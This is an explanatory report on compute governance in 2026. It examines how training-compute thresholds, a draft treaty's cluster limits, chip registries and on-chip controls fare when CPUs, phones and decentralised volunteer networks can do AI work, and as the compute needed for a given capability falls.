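In April 2025, Ball judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier, including competition, open science and wider access, probably outweighed their added risks. Ball warned that this could change with later models, and treated openness at the frontier separately from openness in general. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the earlier judgement may no longer hold. Holding back a model's weights matters more if the model can find serious software flaws than if it mainly writes essays.

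Much of this depends on whether a developer publishes a model's weights, and the United States has little control over that decision. The AI Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights covered only certain closed models, and the November 2026 rule removed that category, according to Morrison Foerster. Several of the largest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, which an American limit on releases would not bind.

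Restricting the hardware would be a poor substitute. The Macs, gaming GPUs and servers that can run downloaded models have many other uses, and a licence requirement for large server CPUs would mostly affect banks, hospitals and web companies that have no interest in running these models.

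## Training thresholds and chip registries when CPUs can do AI work

Governments can use hardware to control the training of models more easily than their use, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips, while a downloaded model needs one server to run. They can limit the number of operations used to train a model, whatever chips perform them, or they can track the chips. CPUs with matrix units cause little trouble for limits on operations, but they make chip tracking considerably harder because someone has to decide which chips to track.

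### Four properties, three kinds of hardware

The standard argument for compute governance comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models because it has four properties:

- It is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
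- It is excludable, because a government can keep a physical chip away from a buyer.
- It is quantifiable, because people can measure, report and verify it.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, because a few companies dominate steps such as chip design and fabrication.

A rack of 20 servers, each with two 128-core Xeons that have AMX, equals about 11 Nvidia H100 GPUs by Total Processing Performance (TPP), the score in US export rules. The processors' combined peak performance is easy to calculate, and only Intel makes chips with AMX. But from outside, the rack looks the same as one that runs a bank's databases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty and estimates that intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as 10,000 H100 equivalents. Below 100 H100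 equivalents, finding a data centre may become quite difficult.

A cloud company can monitor its own machines more closely. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw, network traffic and accelerator use. CPU servers have no accelerators to monitor, but the share of instructions that multiply and add should still reveal AI work. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work.

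Nearly all phones use Arm's instruction set, so their supply is concentrated, but a government could not use that choke point without cutting off billions of ordinary customers. A phone training a model overnight while it charges also looks like any other phone.

LineShine is easy to detect because it draws 42 megawatts and leads a public ranking, and its users publish papers about their training runs. But Ansari points out that electricity readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulation, and LineShine runs all three. Cutting China off from foreign chips did not prevent the machine from being built, because its supply chain probably lies largely inside China. Its size depends on the measure, since it equals 11,000 H100s in BF16 and 22,000 by TPP.

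### Counting operations instead of chips

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

A developer can calculate total training compute from the model's size and the number of training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, whether it trains on GPUs, Xeons or LineShine. LineShine would need about 75 days to reach that total.

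The rule has other weaknesses. Ansari notes that the threshold is fixed, while the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the limit to 10²⁶. The Act allows updates but contains no formula for them. Regulators also depend on developers' own figures, since the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical check. A developer could understate the total or divide the work so no single part has to be reported.

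CPUs make it slightly easier to conceal a large training run, because a regulator who searched only for GPU purchases would miss the CPUs. But the number needed would be hard to overlook. Ten thousand recent Xeons, each running at the 40 TFLOP/s that researchers have measured, would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, and Intel would know who had bought them.

President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, also required cloud providers to report clusters that ran above 10²⁰ operations per second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. LineShine peaks at about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ in INT8, so a cluster of the same size would have reached less than half the threshold. The threshold is simple to apply, but no existing CPU machine comes near it.

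### A treaty limit of 16 H100 equivalents

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of superintelligent AI. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from inspectors.

These limits are low enough to affect existing CPU machines. Fugaku-LLM, which took about 3 × 10²² operations to train, would have needed approval. LineShine would pass 10²⁴ operations in seven and a half days at the speed its users have measured.

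To stop secret training, the draft also requires owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. In 2025 the 16 chips cost around $500,000, more than nearly all hobbyists can afford.

The draft describes AI chips as circuits designed mainly for AI, including GPUs, TPUs and NPUs, and adds that hardware designed for other purposes may count if it "can be effectively repurposed". Scher and colleagues concede that no bright line separates AI chips from the rest. They rely instead on the total capacity of a cluster, so a large enough group of CPUs would fall under the rule. The limit of 16 H100s equals a TPP of 253,184:

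| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 16 |
| LX2, the processor in LineShine | 7,680 | 33 |
| 128-core Xeon at 2.0 GHz | 4,190 | 61 |
| AMD EPYC 9996 at its base clock | 1,340 | 189 |
| Laptop with an 80 TOPS NPU | 640 | 396 |

Many ordinary data centres would pass the limit because they have more than 61 large server processors. An office with 400 new laptops would also pass it, because the draft treats chips in the same place as a cluster even if they never work together. The rule is meant to spare ordinary people, and it does spare individual owners, but it would cover many businesses that don't train models.

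The draft's second limit is 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s. If a CPU counts as an AI chip and its ordinary memory counts as accelerator memory, one server with 1,536 GB exceeds the limit. The phrase "accelerator memory" suggests that negotiators would exclude ordinary memory, but they would have to state that explicitly.

CPUs that do AI work would also make inspection harder. The draft asks countries to avoid keeping AI chips beside other computer hardware, so that inspectors can more easily tell what the AI chips are doing, but a Xeon uses the same cores for AI and other work. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors may have to deal with data centres that mix AI chips and other hardware.

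Peak scores also make CPUs look more capable than they are. At 40 TFLOP/s each, 61 Xeons would take 47 days to reach 10²² operations, more than six times as long as the 16 H100s. Negotiators could exempt processors without high-bandwidth memory, which would leave out most servers and all these laptops but still cover LineShine. That exemption would need regular review, because better software can close part of the gap. One team made training on LineShine ten times as fast without changing the hardware.

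### Controls inside the chip

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a small extra processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, that can prove what the chip has computed or block forbidden work. An international body would register these devices, other AI-relevant chips, data centres and chip factories, and inspect random samples.

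Aarne and Petrie leave the definition of an AI-relevant chip to future negotiators. They argue that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still workable, and cite the US export category 3A090. They say buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling after the October 2023 update, which suggests that the definition covered the right chips. The example is less reassuring for CPUs, because the wording of 3A090 is unclear about whether it covers them.

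Chip registries would probably exempt consumer GPUs, even though the best gaming cards are not dramatically slower at AI than data-centre chips, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice a company that bought enough of them to matter. The same reasoning would exempt phones and laptops. It works poorly for server CPUs, since companies legitimately buy them by the thousand and install them in data centres.

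The checking processor would also be more intrusive on a CPU, because a server CPU handles payments, medical records and email, and all of that would pass through it. On a GPU that does little except AI, it would mostly check AI work. The technology is still immature even for GPUs. Ansari reports estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and that such chips would take another four years to become widespread.

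In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing a chip down instead of stopping it. They simulated a GPU similar to Nvidia's A100 and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran language models. With an eighth of the usual cache, prefill lost up to 80% of its speed and decode hardly changed. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed decode but hardly changed prefill. Most of the other programs they tested slowed down much less, whereas switching off GPU cores slowed nearly everything.

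Ma and Forzani's design is for GPUs, but they modelled its cache control on Cache Allocation Technology, an Intel CPU feature that limits how much cache a program can fill. Intel's version is meant to share a processor fairly, and the server's owner controls it. Ma and Forzani's version would have no software controls, so neither the owner nor an AI model running on the chip could turn it off.

Disabling a CPU's matrix unit would be a simpler control. It would slow training severely, but a person running a downloaded model would mainly wait longer for each answer to begin.

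### Ten billion TOPS in people's pockets

Bergey projects that Arm's matrix extensions, SME and SME2, will add more than 10 billion TOPS across over three billion devices by 2030. That is about 3.3 TOPS per device, a little less than the 4 TOPS of the faster matrix unit in Apple's M4.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts AI chips to H100 equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 reaches about 1,980 TOPS, so Arm's total comes to

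*10 billion TOPS ÷ 1,980 TOPS = about 5 million H100 equivalents*

That is a third of the world's AI chips at the start of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. But the figure for Arm's devices is a forecast for 2030, and the world total is growing quickly. The 8-bit capacity of AI chips grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Data centres are on course to hold about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, according to Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. If those chips are on average as fast as an H100, Arm's devices would add 2.5% to their combined capacity.

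Even so, if three billion devices could work together, they would have a combined peak of 5 × 10²¹ operations per second and could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 33 minutes. This assumes that they run BF16 at half their INT8 speed, as SME does on the M4. None of the proposed chip registries would list most of these devices.

Memory is the first obstacle to training a large model on phones. One training copy of a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 1,000 GB. If 8 GB were available on each phone, 125 phones would have to share a single copy and exchange intermediate results throughout every step.

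### Training over home connections

The exchange of data is a harder problem. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. It then estimates how long computers would need to exchange their corrections after every step for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3:

*2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second = about 8 days per step*

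The factor of 2 covers sending and receiving. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange were limited to ten minutes, the largest model this method could handle would have about 600 million parameters.

Developers get around the limit by communicating less. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its changes to the model, with only a small loss of quality. Machines can also send 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, or send only the largest changes. The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in about 6 × 10²² operations. The machines worked alone for 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results.

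The savings require extra computation. Going from one group of machines to eight wastes about a third of the computing power, and if the trend continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as many operations as a single data centre.

Another approach is to split the model, so that no machine has to hold all of it. Pluralis Research compressed the data that passes between layers by up to 100 times and trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on a network of volunteers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier project in which volunteers with consumer hardware finished a training run in 22 days that would have taken a server with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs more than three months. Splitting works better for larger models, because arithmetic grows faster than communication as layers get wider.

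By the end of 2025, the largest runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the biggest models. The largest active network, Templar, sustained 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 60% of LineShine's measured training speed. At that rate it would cross the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 13 days and the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in a little over four months. Matching Templar's speed would take about 550,000 phones, each running at a full speed of 1.65 TFLOP/s.

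The computation used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable but doubts that volunteers will assemble enough hardware to reach the frontier this decade. Volunteer runs could still pass legal thresholds. At its peak, folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

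*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) goes further, arguing that if developers can break training into local tasks that fit consumer machines, networks of small participants could train capable models, which would undermine the properties that make computing power governable. The results so far, however, remain well short of the frontier.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that some large companies have already trained frontier models across several of their own data centres. Each site is still large and visible, but a company could keep the share of training at each one below a reporting limit. A community network, by contrast, has no central operator whom a government could order to stop.

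Scattered CPU servers may be most useful after the main training run, in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many sample answers and the training program adjusts the weights towards the better ones. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines, and those writing answers did four times as much computing as those updating the weights. Memory speed limits how fast the machines write answers, and they can use weights that are a few steps out of date. A CPU server with fast memory and an ordinary connection therefore suits that job much better than the rest of training.

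### When less computing power is enough

Falling requirements are a bigger threat to these rules than phones or volunteers. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability drops about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, and Scher and colleagues both use. A treaty that wanted to keep the same capability out of unregistered hands would have to shrink its cluster limit just as fast:

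| Years after the treaty sets its limit | Limit, H100 equivalents | 128-core Xeons that reach it | Laptops with 80 TOPS NPUs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 61 | 396 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 7 | 44 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

Scher and colleagues published their limit in November 2025, so by this arithmetic it should already be about five H100s. The table overstates the danger from CPUs because they reach a smaller share of their peak performance than GPUs do, but a sixfold difference would delay the result by less than two years.

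*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the viability of compute governance as an open research question. It notes that rival countries can watch each other's AI projects partly because frontier training needs thousands of chips, and that this could change.

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead restrict research into better training methods, so that the computation needed for training stops falling. Hardware limits alone would not stop that fall, according to Barnett, who studied 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The published experiments for about half of them needed no more than eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, was developed on a machine with eight older GPUs and a combined peak of 85 TFLOP/s. A single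 48-core Xeon with AMX now has a higher peak in BF16, and at 20 TFLOP/s it could repeat the transformer experiments in about 23 days.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so the real totals, including failed attempts, were higher. New innovations also need more hardware each year. If the trends continue, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research.

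Aarne and Petrie answer that better methods also help the owners of large clusters. A laboratory with a thousand times the hardware can use the same improvement to train a much stronger model, then use that model to defend against weaker ones. They conclude that rules need to cover only the most capable models at any given time, not every model above a fixed level of capability. Ownership figures support the first part of this argument, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

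Staying ahead does not guarantee protection, however. A stronger model can find a software flaw before an attacker does, but people still have to install the fix. Scher and colleagues cite biological weapons as a possible case where attack takes few resources and defence may be infeasibly difficult. For such harms, the weaker model's absolute ability matters, and the largest laboratories' lead helps only if they use it to develop vaccines, detection or other defences in time.
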